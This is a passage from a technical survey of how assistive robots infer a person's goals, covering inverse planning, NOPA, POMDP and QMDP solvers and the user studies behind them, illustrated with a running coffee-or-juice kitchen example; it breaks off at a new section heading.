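With a threshold of 0.9, the robot finds nothing to do. At 0.7, it builds "ther", which helps with either word. At 0.4, it commits to "mother". At 0.3, it tries to put both "o" and "a" directly on top of the same "t", which is impossible.

A threshold above one half prevents that kind of clash. If no possible goal contains both of two conditions, their necessities can't add up to more than 1, so they can't both exceed 0.5. But a higher threshold leaves the robot idle more often. Alice's coffee and juice have nothing in common, so with a threshold of 0.9 the robot would do nothing at first, fetch the grounds if she took the mug (0.92), and keep waiting if she took the glass (0.83). The threshold doesn't reflect how much a wrong drink would annoy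 her or how much a delay would matter.

The merged conditions can serve three kinds of interaction. An assistive robot tries to bring them about, and an adversarial one tries to prevent them. An independent robot has its own task but adds the person's likely conditions to its goal so that it doesn't undo their work. Freedman and Zilberstein (2018), in *Roles that Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition with Planning Can Play*, compare these robots to a video game's companions, enemies and bystanders.

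Once the robot has a goal, the planner makes a joint plan for the robot and the person, starting from the current situation. The robot carries out its own part and checks whether the person is following the plan. If not, it updates the probabilities, merges the likely goals again and makes a new plan. Pike needs its alternatives in advance, whereas this method can produce new ones during the task. However, it is optimistic to expect the person to follow the joint plan, since they have never seen it and have no reason to follow it.

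According to Freedman and Zilberstein's 2018 paper, Geib and colleagues' robot recognised the person's task, predicted the coming subtasks and asked permission to do some of them. Freedman and colleagues avoided such questions because they expected frequent negotiation to take too much of the person's attention.

### Playing the block game with people

The 2017 paper also introduced a metric for how much the interaction helps. In the notice for a University of Aberdeen talk, *Towards Closed-Loop Interactive Autonomous Systems*, Freedman later wrote that the system worked in mathematical and computational evaluation, but that "things went wrong when people interacted with an implementation."

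In a 2019 block-game demonstration, Freedman and colleagues found that low thresholds easily produced impossible goals, as when "mother" clashed with "father". The planner then found no plan and the assistant passed its turn, which looked to the player as if it had nothing useful to do. In a few games, the assistant was holding a block the player needed and never put it down. A default goal of keeping its hand empty would have let those players finish by themselves. The researchers also ask whether a planner could satisfy as many of the conflicting conditions as possible instead of giving up.

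Even a workable joint plan could puzzle people, because it sometimes put actions in an unexpected order or included ones that seemed unnecessary. One player read the program's debugging output to find out which actions the plan assigned to the player, and said this information would have helped explain the program's behaviour.

Other players started treating the game as a puzzle and chose moves that would make their word obvious to the program. Freedman and colleagues ask whether this defeats the purpose of an assistant that is supposed to adapt to people. This behaviour also complicates any test of the method, because players who try to be easy to read will make the recogniser look more accurate than it would be with someone simply doing a task.

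## Inferring the goal that makes the actions sensible: inverse planning

Ramírez and Geffner infer a goal by comparing the costs of whole plans, whereas inverse planning starts from single actions. It models the person as a planner who usually picks the better action for their goal, then infers that goal from the person's actions.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) developed the idea in *Action understanding as inverse planning* to explain how people understand one another. They describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. An onlooker might conclude that she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has just posted a letter and is off to her next errand. Either explanation makes her actions sensible. According to Baker and colleagues, people find such explanations by assuming that others act fairly efficiently to get what they want.

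### A person who usually picks the better action

Baker and colleagues describe the person's situation as an MDP in which every action has a cost until the person reaches the goal. The probability of each action then follows the Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax:

P(action | situation, goal) = e^(−β × C(action)) ÷ (sum of e^(−β × C) over all available actions)

C(action) is the person's expected cost of taking that action now and then continuing to the goal. Actions with a lower C are more likely, but those with a higher C remain possible. The observer calculates these probabilities for every goal and uses them as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

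Alice chooses once between two containers. If she wants coffee and beta is 1, the probability that she takes the mug is e^(−4) ÷ (e^(−4) + e^(−6)), or 0.88. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives the same result.

The two methods give different results when a person makes several choices. Suppose someone chooses between two options three times, and each time picks the one that saves 2 units of effort if they want goal A. If they want goal B, the two options are always equally good. With equal priors and beta at 1, both methods give A a probability of 64% after the first choice. The Boltzmann rule counts each further choice as new evidence, so A reaches 85% after the third. Ramírez and Geffner's formula stays at 64%, because a person who wants A can avoid the observed sequence by choosing differently once, which takes 2 extra units of effort however long the sequence is.

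With the Boltzmann rule, the robot can also update its belief after each action without recomputing how the person might have reached the current situation. But it needs to know the cost of every available action, for every goal, in each situation the person passes through.

Beta determines how much the robot learns from what Alice does:

| Beta | Probability of the mug if she wants coffee | Belief in coffee after she takes the mug | Belief in juice after she takes the glass |
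|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

With beta at 0.2, the robot assumes Alice often takes the less convenient container, so seeing her take the mug raises its belief that she wants coffee only from 0.60 to 0.69. Seeing her take the glass is just enough evidence to cancel out her usual preference for coffee. With beta at 3, a single odd choice would make the robot almost certain of the wrong drink. The right value of beta also depends on the units of cost, because doubling all of Alice's costs has the same effect as doubling beta.

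### Comparing the model with human judgements

Baker and colleagues tested whether people interpret movement this way. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of "aliens", shown as small circles, moving through simple mazes with three marked goals. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

The participants took account of routes the alien could have taken but didn't. When the wall in the middle of the maze had a gap that offered a shortcut to goal B, and the alien went around the wall instead, they thought B was less likely to be its goal. When the wall had no gap, the same movement didn't make B seem less likely.

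The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule that looked only at the alien's latest movement. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw an alien's past routes and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and the participants' average ratings.

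| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best planning model. It failed mainly when the latest steps suited two goals but the whole path favoured one. No version of inverse planning performed best in all three experiments, so the results support inverse planning in general more than any particular model of goals. The best-fitting value of beta also varied, from 0.5 in the second experiment to 5 in the third, which gives a robot's designer little guidance on what value to use.

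These experiments measured how people interpret others' actions, but a robot needs to know how people actually act, which may be different. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may often act irrationally and may understand one another through a model simpler than the truth.

### NOPA: proposing goals, checking them and choosing how to help

Planning for every possible goal is feasible in a maze with three goals, but the simulated household tasks given to the robot helper in *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) have 661. NOPA (Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance) uses a neural network to pick out goals worth considering and inverse planning to check them.

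The network proposes 20 goals at a time, based only on the home's initial and current states. It doesn't use the steps in between because it was trained on recordings of a simulated person working alone, and a helper's actions would make those steps differ from the recordings. For each proposed goal, a planner then simulates what the person would do over the next 15 steps. The planner tries a limited number of action sequences, and a designer can make the simulated person more or less rational by changing that limit.

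When the person acts, NOPA drops every proposal whose simulated plan doesn't include the action. The remaining proposals count equally, so if 12 of 16 put a plate on the kitchen table, NOPA gives that outcome a probability of 75%. Once no proposals are left, or 15 steps have passed, the network proposes another 20.

NOPA then chooses a subgoal for the helper, such as "a plate is on the kitchen table" or "the person is holding a fork". It considers everything that appears in the proposed goals or along the way in the simulated plans, and gives each subgoal e a value:

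V(e) = w_r × p(e) × max(L_M(e) − L_H(e), 0) − w_c × L_H(e) − w_m × ΔD(e)

Here p(e) is the share of remaining proposals that include the subgoal. L_M(e) is the number of steps the person would need to reach it, and L_H(e) is the number the helper would need. ΔD(e) is how much further the home would be from its original state once the subgoal is reached. The three w's are fixed weights. The first term is therefore the time the helper can expect to save, the second is the helper's effort, and the third is the disturbance to the home.

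Suppose the person has taken two forks out of a cabinet and will probably want plates too, but could be setting either the kitchen table or the coffee table. Half the proposals put the plates on each table, but in all of them the person has to pick up the plates first. With invented numbers, weights of 1 and disturbance left out, the values might be:

| Subgoal | p | Person's steps | Helper's steps | Value |
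|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates on the kitchen table, table uncertain | 0.5 | 25 | 10 | −2.5 |
| Plates in the person's hands | 1 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Plates on the kitchen table, table known | 1 | 25 | 10 | 5 |

While the helper is uncertain which table the person wants, it hands over the plates and lets the person choose. Once it knows, it does better to put the plates there itself. The subgoals also include the objects' original positions, so the helper can return a fork that nobody needs.

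The helper takes the first step towards the most valuable subgoal, and then NOPA repeats the whole process. Puig and colleagues define the problem as a MOMDP in which only the person's goal is hidden, but they consider searching for the best helping plan at every step to require too much computation. The value formula compares subgoals one at a time and doesn't include any benefit from learning more before acting.

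### Dropping a goal after one unexpected action

NOPA's check is closer to Pike's consistency test than to the Boltzmann rule. If the simulated plans for juice all use a glass, NOPA drops juice as soon as Alice takes the mug, whereas the Boltzmann rule with beta at 1 still gives juice a probability of 8%. Unlike Pike, NOPA can bring juice back, because the network may propose it again in the next round. Until then, which could be up to 15 steps later, the helper acts as though juice were impossible.

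Unlike Pike, NOPA can also drop a goal that fits Alice's actions, because it compares what she does with only one simulated plan for each proposed goal. If the planner simulated her taking a blue mug to make coffee and she takes a red one, NOPA drops that coffee proposal. Proposing 20 goals reduces this problem, since several proposals can have the same goal but different plans.

### Online Watch-And-Help

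Puig and colleagues tested NOPA in Online Watch-And-Help, a set of simulated household tasks such as setting a table, loading a dishwasher and stocking a fridge. They trained the network on 6,000 examples in five apartments and tested NOPA on 100 tasks in two others. They measured "speedup", which is the number of steps the person needed alone divided by the number needed with help, minus 1. A speedup of 1 means help halved the number of steps.

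In the main test, a planner controlled the simulated person. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speedup of 1.29. NOPA fell short of that but beat every helper that had to work without this information:

- one that acted on the network's single most likely goal
- one that used NOPA's goal inference, planned for each remaining goal and took the most common first action
- one that looked for the subgoal most common across all kinds of goals, without trying to infer the person's own
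- one that picked a goal at random.

NOPA's lead over the first of these grew when the network had only 300 training examples, because a less accurate network makes it riskier to rely on a single guess. Removing the inverse-planning check reduced the speedup and delayed accurate inference. Without the disturbance term, the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home and was slightly slower.

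In one task, the person had to set the kitchen table for three. At step 2 the person walked towards the dishwasher, and NOPA dropped goals involving food elsewhere in the room. When the person took a fork at step 8, NOPA inferred that they were setting a table for at least one person, and the helper went to get a plate. At step 10 the person headed for the kitchen table, which identified it as the table to be set. NOPA inferred the number of places only after observing more actions.

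The main test is biased towards inverse planning because NOPA predicted the simulated person's actions with the same planner that controlled that person. Puig and colleagues therefore asked ten people to control the person in the simulation. Over 40 trials, they worked alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, the one that used only the most likely goal, or the one that picked a goal at random. The helpers ranked in the same order as before, and NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly from its speedup with the planner-controlled person (p = 0.40). That is encouraging, but a comparison on only ten tasks could easily miss a substantial difference.

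### When people don't plan as the model does

The Boltzmann rule treats a person's mistakes as independent, but people often repeat the same mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the robot already knows that the commuter is going to work, the Boltzmann rule still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it doesn't use past choices to infer the commuter's habits.

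Laidlaw and Dragan also tested the rule on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. It predicted the players' next actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. They conclude that a model that can't explain what people do when their goal is known won't recover the right goal when it is unknown. This is a serious concern, but a model that predicts moves badly can still rank goals correctly if its errors are similar for all of them.

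Other mistakes can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who goes to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann rule concludes that the person values the nearby reward about as much as the distant one, or more. In the paper's simulations, irrational behaviour did much less harm when the robot modelled it correctly than when the robot wrongly assumed the Boltzmann rule.

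Adjusting beta only partly solves the problem. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that fitting beta to a simulated person could help but couldn't always capture a systematic bias. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets beta vary with the situation, so a model can represent someone who is careful in one place and careless in another.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, instead model people with limited time and attention for planning. Their simulated person searches for a plan up to a randomly chosen limit, carries out a promising partial plan found so far, then searches again. In one of their examples, someone in a maze uses their only key on the first door towards a blue gem, without realising they will need two more. They can no longer reach the gem,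 but an observer can still tell that they wanted it. Ramírez and Geffner's method can't explain such failures well because it assumes the person can always reach the goal.

Eight people watched a traveller follow ten of these maze paths, six of which were inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the traveller wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search model and at 0.51 with a model based on the Boltzmann rule. In one case, the Boltzmann model kept favouring the wrong gem after the traveller had turned back, because it treated turning back as a fairly likely mistake.

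Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried the limited-search model on the actions of five people. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the right goal first in 79% of maze problems with three possible goals and 73% of block-spelling problems with five. This test is more relevant to a robot than the judgement test, but five people are too few to show how well the model works in general. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) later combined limited search with the Boltzmann rule and extended the method to goals not listed in advance.

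Laidlaw and Dragan address habits by applying the exponential formula to a person's whole policy. Each policy starts with a probability that depends on how well it works, and the robot updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Once the person has taken the longer route for four days, policies that include it become much more likely. In Overcooked, this method predicted people's actions almost as well as a model trained on recordings of human players, using only observations from a game of less than three minutes, though it also needed the players' goal as input.

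*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether people plan at all in many everyday situations. Someone who waits for a green light and then crosses may just be following a routine. The paper's method, ROTE, uses a language model to write short programs that could explain the person's behaviour, then weighs them using Bayes' rule. ROTE predicted people's next actions in a grid world about as well as human observers did. It was also more accurate than AutoToM, which combines inverse planning with goals and beliefs suggested by a language model.

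The test suited ROTE, since the researchers had asked participants to follow ten set routines, such as patrolling the grid clockwise. Human observers still predicted some routines better than ROTE did, including one with a clear goal, moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE also predicts actions without identifying a goal. That may be enough for a robot that only has to keep out of someone's way, but a robot that fetches things needs to know what the person will want.

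### Language models in place of the planner

Recent systems keep the basic structure of inverse planning but often replace the planner. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds a structure with a human partner but can't see the partner's target. A language model predicts what the partner would do for each possible target, then compares the predictions with what the partner did. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), a robot that shares control with a human operator learns a separate policy for each goal and favours the goals whose policies best match the operator's commands.

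Language models can also suggest which options the person is choosing between. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard tests of inverse planning usually skip this step by giving the model a list of options, although people have to think of the options themselves.

Asking a language model to evaluate many goals after every action is slow. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) moves most of this computation to training. The model suggests several goals with probabilities, and gets a higher reward when those goals make the person's observed actions likely. Other terms in the reward favour plausible goals and discourage premature certainty. Nobody has to label the person's true goals, and the trained model can produce a new belief in a single pass.

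Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero on Online Watch-And-Help, using NOPA's method for choosing subgoals. With Qwen3-4B, a small language model, training raised the speedup from 2.3% to 19.1%. Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable general-purpose model, reached 17.7% without this training. Qwen3-4B reached only 10.3% when trained to give one goal at a time, which supports NOPA's approach of keeping several possible goals open. The baselines did not include NOPA's own goal inference, so the results don't show whether MindZero or NOPA infers goals better.

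In another test with 12 people, the speedup was 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash, but the difference was not statistically significant. During training for these household tasks, a language model estimated how likely each action was. MindZero therefore doesn't need an explicit formula for human rationality, but it does depend on the language model's estimates of human behavior being realistic.

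Even with a perfect model of the person, a robot can't use an action to tell apart two goals that make it equally likely. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that there is a limit to how well standard methods of this kind can perform when the available actions are equally good for the task. They propose that the person deliberately choose an action that reveals the goal, and that the robot expect this. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) instead has the robot steer the person towards situations where different goals would require different next moves.

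## Choosing actions under uncertainty about intent: POMDPs

In a POMDP, the person's intent is a hidden part of the state, and each thing the person does is evidence about it. The robot values each action by the reward it expects over the rest of the task, including reward that comes from being better informed later. Freedman and Zilberstein's threshold and Puig and colleagues' value formula pick the best action for what the robot believes now, without counting what it might learn next.

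Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) helped bring POMDPs from operations research into AI with *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. They stress that the framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. A robot that stops to ask a question gains information but arrives later, and one that drives into a dead end learns that the route is blocked.

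Researchers in goal recognition later took up the idea. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) points out that standard methods assume an observer who only watches, and uses a POMDP to let the observer act as well. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes another early version, by Shvo and McIlraith. Their observer rules out goals, somewhat as Pike rules out plans, but also acts to gather evidence.

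### The belief update and the value equation

Let b(s) be the probability the robot gives to state s. The robot takes action a and observes o. Its new belief in each state s′ is:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s [P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)] ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum predicts how the world may have changed, and the first factor weights each possibility by how well it explains the observation. If the person's goal g is the only hidden variable and doesn't change, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule, with the person's latest action as the evidence.

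The value of a belief is the expected total reward if the robot acts as well as possible from then on:

V(b) = max over a of { Σ_s b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × Σ_o P(o | a, b) × V(b′) }

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and γ here is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The second sum covers every observation the robot might make after the action, multiplying each observation's probability by the value of the belief it would lead to.

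Learning about the person's intent raises the value of the robot's belief because a robot that is surer of the intent can choose a more suitable action. The equation has no separate bonus for information. Kaelbling and colleagues connect this to the value of information, where reducing uncertainty is worthwhile only if the improvement in value exceeds the reward given up to get it.

### Solving Alice's problem

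At the start, the robot gives coffee a probability of 0.6. With beta at 1 and no discounting, its options are worth:

| Robot's first move | What follows | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee grounds | Right with probability 0.6 | 2 |
| Fetch the juice | Right with probability 0.4 | −2 |
| Ask Alice | She answers, and the robot fetches the right item | 7 |
| Wait for her to take a container | After a mug, fetch the grounds; after a glass, ask | 7.8, minus the cost of waiting |

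To value waiting, the robot has to work out what it would do after Alice picks each container. She takes the mug with probability 0.58, which raises the belief in coffee to 0.92 and makes fetching the grounds worth 8.3. She takes the glass with probability 0.42, which raises the belief in juice to 0.83. The robot should then ask, because asking is still worth 7 and fetching the juice only 6.6. The average value of waiting is 0.58 × 8.3 + 0.42 × 7, or about 7.8, so waiting is the best first move if the delay reduces the score by less than about 0.8 points.

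If p is the probability of the likelier drink, fetching it is worth 20p − 10 points, which exceeds the 7 points for asking when p is above 0.85. This threshold follows from the points assigned to each outcome, whereas in Freedman and Zilberstein's method the designer has to choose one. If the penalty for a wrong item were 40 points instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 0.94 and the robot would ask even after seeing the mug.

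When beta is 0.2, the robot's belief in the more likely drink reaches only 0.69 after the mug and 0.50 after the glass, so it would have to ask in either case. The robot should ask at once, since waiting would only delay the question.

### The QMDP shortcut

Many systems avoid solving the full equation by using QMDP, an approximation from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The robot first solves the problem separately for each goal, as if it knew that goal. It then averages the results:

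Q(b, a) = Σ_g b(g) × Q_g(a)

Q_g(a) is the value of taking action a now and acting perfectly for goal g afterwards. The robot accounts for its current uncertainty but assumes it will know the goal from the next step on, whatever it does.

In Alice's case, QMDP values waiting at 10 points minus the delay penalty, because it assumes that the robot will then know her drink and fetch the right item. It therefore ranks waiting above asking whenever the penalty is less than 3, although the correct threshold is about 0.8. QMDP would give the same result if she chose containers at random.

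QMDP values the question at 7, which happens to be correct, but it would give the same value if the robot couldn't hear Alice's answer. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each period it waits and can always wait again. QMDP then rates fetching above waiting only when the belief passes 0.95, so the robot would still wait after seeing the mug. If nothing else Alice did revealed her drink, the robot would never fetch anything or ask.

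Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, observed something similar when 12 graduate students cooked dishes in a simulated kitchen. The program had to infer which of eight recipes each person was following. When it used a version of QMDP, it tended to wait until one dish was much more likely than the others, but it still saved users 54% of their actions, relative to the fewest they would have needed alone. When it used a rule that assumed it would act once and then leave the person to finish, it helped more readily and saved 64%.

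In their other game, the user crossed a grid to collect wood, food or gold while the assistant opened doors. The two rules saved 51% and 55% of actions, compared with 25% for opening doors at random and 78% for an assistant that knew the goal. Fern and colleagues then simulated users and let the assistant look as many as three steps ahead. The saving rose from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen game, looking ahead made no significant difference.

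These results suggest that a short-sighted rule is often good enough, but the games suited it. In the door game, opening a wrong door carried no larger penalty than doing nothing. The assistant could not ask questions in either game, so the tests left out the choice that QMDP handles worst.

QMDP accounts for how bad a mistake would be. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares it with drawing a goal at random from the belief and following the plan for that goal. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable, QMDP kept both reachable. In one problem where the program had inferred the wrong goal, QMDP failed, while the random method sometimes helped.

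### Early assistants

Some of the first POMDPs with human intent as a hidden variable dealt with everyday social situations. Broz, Nourbakhsh and Simmons (2008), in *Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Time-State Aggregated POMDPs*, modelled riding a lift and driving among other cars. Timing matters in both, so the model needs many copies of the same physical situation at different moments. They merged copies with similar rewards, which produced a smaller model that was faster to solve and performed comparably.

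Broz (2008), in *Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, found that models that included time and hidden intention earned more reward in the driving task than simpler models. People also rated the models' behaviour as more natural and socially appropriate. Broz, Nourbakhsh and Simmons (2011), in *Designing POMDP Models of Socially Situated Tasks*, adjusted such a model with data from pairs of people and then used it to control a robot.

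*POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez) describes sidekicks for cooperative video games. A sidekick could act to make the player reveal an intention, or hedge by doing something useful for several possible intentions. Fern and colleagues contrast their assistant with COACH, which prompted people with dementia as they washed their hands. COACH's designers knew the goal, and the hidden variable was the person's responsiveness, so the model was small enough to solve exactly.

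### Offline and online solvers

An offline solver computes a policy for every belief before the task starts. Kaelbling and colleagues describe such a policy as a tree in which each action is followed by a branch for each possible observation. For example, a two-step tree could have the robot wait, then fetch the grounds after seeing a mug or ask a question after seeing a glass. With four robot actions and two possible observations after each, there are 64 two-step trees, 16,384 three-step trees and more than a billion four-step trees. Solvers can discard most of these because other trees are always at least as good, but the number of trees grows so quickly that exact methods are limited to small problems.

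Planning is still hard in the worst case when only the person's goal is hidden. Fern and colleagues proved that such problems are PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, which makes them at least as hard as the NP-complete problem Pike has to solve, and probably harder. Their proof relies on people whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the end. They consider such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic assistance, so the result matters less in practice than it seems to.

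The number of states is a more practical concern. In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, 2026), each state combines the assigned task, the human's and robot's activities, the distance between human and robot, and the worker's motivation and aggression. By the paper's formula, a model that distinguishes 10 kinds of task and activity has 36,000 states, and one that distinguishes 20 has 288,000.

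An online solver plans only from the robot's current belief, then plans again after the next observation. The widely used solver POMCP represents the belief as a set of guesses about the hidden state. For example, 600 of 1,000 guesses might be that Alice wants coffee. In each simulation, the program draws one guess, tries a series of robot actions, simulates Alice's responses and adds up the rewards. It runs more simulations of actions that have done well so far, then chooses the best action. When Alice actually takes a container, the program keeps the guesses consistent with that observation.

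Saborío and Hertzberg (2024), in *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning*, used online solvers to choose the actions of a robot that helps a simulated worker assemble two toy trucks. The robot restocks six containers of parts and brings one of two glues. The model has more than 10¹¹ states. It uses a small program to simulate the worker's next action, with some randomness, instead of a plan library.

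They emphasise that planning is difficult because the reward for a good delivery comes late. Restocking the right part immediately lowers the score by 2 points, but the 5 points for a finished truck may arrive many steps later, and a simulation that stops early never reaches them. Their solver, RAGE, adds a bonus during planning whenever a simulated action brings the worker's goal closer. At their best settings, RAGE averaged −6.0 and POMCP averaged −11.5. Both solvers finished the trucks when they had enough simulations per step, but their scores stayed negative because observing and delivering reduced them.

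### Supplying parts for an insect hotel

Saborío, Vinci and colleagues implemented this approach on a mobile robot in *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants*. A worker builds one of two types of insect hotel, a small wooden shelter made of colour-coded parts. Some parts belong to both types and some to only one. The robot uses two overhead cameras to estimate which hotel the worker is building, which parts are missing and how far the work has got. It then decides whether to look again or fetch a part.

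The cameras detect parts but not the worker's movements, so the robot detects an action only after the worker has finished it. If it misidentifies an object or drops a part, the planner can observe again or reassess whether another attempt is worthwhile. The designers didn't have to write a separate rule for each error.

They tested resistance to sensor noise in simulation, using smaller, four-part hotels and 100 runs per setting. They lowered sensor accuracy to as little as 0.5, which they treat as maximum uncertainty. With 256 simulations per step, both POMCP and RAGE consistently completed the hotels, even when accuracy was very low. Scores improved with better sensors and more simulations, and were substantially higher with RAGE. Completion alone is weak evidence that the robot recognised the worker's intent, because a robot that kept bringing missing parts would eventually supply the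 right ones.

The robot's choices are easier to see in a second test, where the worker was building a type-A hotel and three parts were missing: a yellow one that both types use, a dark green one for type A and a black one for type B. The robot first brought the yellow part, which was useful whatever the worker intended. After more observation it brought the dark green part and left the black one in storage.

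The researchers ran this scenario 20 times in a physics simulator, and the worker finished the hotel every time. The average run took 344 seconds, of which the worker spent 227 waiting for parts. The robot needed 192 seconds to find and carry them, and planning caused further delays. A worker left idle for two thirds of the job would probably prefer a robot that brought every missing part early. The researchers didn't test such a robot, so the runs don't show whether inferring intent saved any time.

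When all the type-specific parts were missing and the robot couldn't tell which hotel the worker wanted, it brought a part for one type. If the worker didn't use it, the robot brought a part for the other type. The first delivery was both an attempt to help and a test of which hotel the worker wanted, the kind of double purpose that Kaelbling and colleagues describe. When the worker was slow or inactive, however, the robot brought missing parts regardless of progress.

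### Learning a policy over beliefs

*Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) moved the planning back before the task but replaced the exact solver with a neural network. The network receives 22 numbers: the positions of the person and the AI agent, which of nine subtasks remain, and the probability that the person is heading for each. It learns the best action for each combination by trial and error in simulation. During the task, the agent only updates its belief and runs the network once per step.

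The simulated person can err in two ways. At each step, the person takes the best action for the current subtask with probability q and otherwise moves at random. After finishing a subtask, the person chooses the next one sensibly with probability α and otherwise picks any that remain. The agent sees only the person's position, so it infers their likely actions from changes in position.

Lin and colleagues tested the agent in a maze where each completed subtask earned 100 points and each step lost 2. They compared it with agents that planned for the most likely intent, took the most likely action, or weighted the possible intents by probability, an approach similar to QMDP. They also gave each agent the true intent or no information about it.

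| Method | True intent | Inferred intent | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learned over beliefs | 776.1 | 775.2 | 773.4 |
| Most likely action | 769.0 | 768.5 | 763.4 |
| Most likely intent | 768.7 | 763.1 | 754.5 |
| Weighted by probability | 769.2 | 764.5 | 754.8 |

The learned policy did best in every column, but with inferred intent it beat the QMDP-like method by only 10.7 points, equal to the penalty for about five steps. When both were given the true intent, it still led by 6.9 points, so most of its lead did not depend on uncertainty about the person's current aim. That part may have come from better planning for what the person would do next.

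The learned policy also lost less than 3 points when it had no information about intent. An agent in this maze can do well by heading for subtasks that the person is unlikely to reach soon, so the test provides little evidence about tasks like Alice's, where a wrong guess has serious consequences. However, the learned policy's lead over the QMDP-like method grew in harder conditions, and was 29 points when movements went as intended only 55% of the time.

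### Rewards and human models

A POMDP gives the best action only for the rewards and probabilities its designer supplies. In a machine-repair task, Saborío and Hertzberg gave the robot 5 points for bringing a tool the worker needed and took away 10 for one the worker didn't need. Based on those two numbers alone, the robot should bring a tool only if the worker is at least two thirds likely to need it. With a penalty of 5, the threshold would be one half.

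The insect-hotel robot brought common parts first for a similar reason. Its designers set a penalty of 10 points for restocking without enough information and a reward of 2 for restocking under ideal conditions, a structure they describe as risk-averse. The robot's caution, which contributed to the worker's long waits, was thus partly a design decision.

Alice's example is just as sensitive. If the penalty for a question were 1 point instead of 3, asking immediately would be worth 9 points and the robot would have no reason to wait. A designer can at least write such numbers down and argue about them, which is harder with a rule whose trade-offs are implicit. But nobody has measured how large the penalty for interrupting Alice should be, and the solver treats the figure as exact.

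The human model matters even more, because it affects both what the robot believes and what it expects to learn. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that how the robot's belief changes after an action depends on the person's entire policy. Alice taking a mug is evidence that she wants coffee only because the robot assumes she would usually have taken a glass for juice. Whether the designer writes this model or the robot learns it from data, the planner cannot check it independently.

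Suppose the robot plans with beta at 1, but Alice chooses containers as if beta were 0.2. The robot waits to see what she takes. If she takes a mug, it fetches the grounds, and if she takes a glass, it asks her. Before the penalty for waiting, it expects 7.8 points but will average only 5.3, because she often takes a mug when she wants juice. Asking at the start would have earned 7.

Some recent systems don't use an explicit human model. *Learning to Assist* (2026) trains a robot arm for assembly on demonstrations of collaboration, so that it maps camera images and a verbal command directly to movements. The method assumes that the current observation is enough to identify what the person intends, as when someone holds out a hand for a part. In Alice's kitchen, that assumption fails until she reaches for a container. Before then, a robot with a POMDP would be deciding whether to wait or ask.

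## Learning how people behave in the shared task

To judge whether waiting was worthwhile, the robot in Alice's kitchen needed to know how often she takes a mug when she wants coffee. In a longer task, the robot also needs to know what she will do next, since fetching things takes time. A POMDP therefore needs two sets of probabilities about the person: how likely each action is for each intent, and how likely the person is to change from one intent to another.

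Inverse planning supplies the first set by assuming that people choose well, but Laidlaw and Dragan's Overcooked tests showed how poor those predictions can be. The assumption is also little help with the second set. A robot can expect an efficient cook to take a short route to the pantry, but it can't predict from this which of two sandwiches the cook will make first. Researchers can instead estimate both sets from recordings of people doing the task, though this is difficult because the recordings show movements and not intents.

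### A policy for each intent

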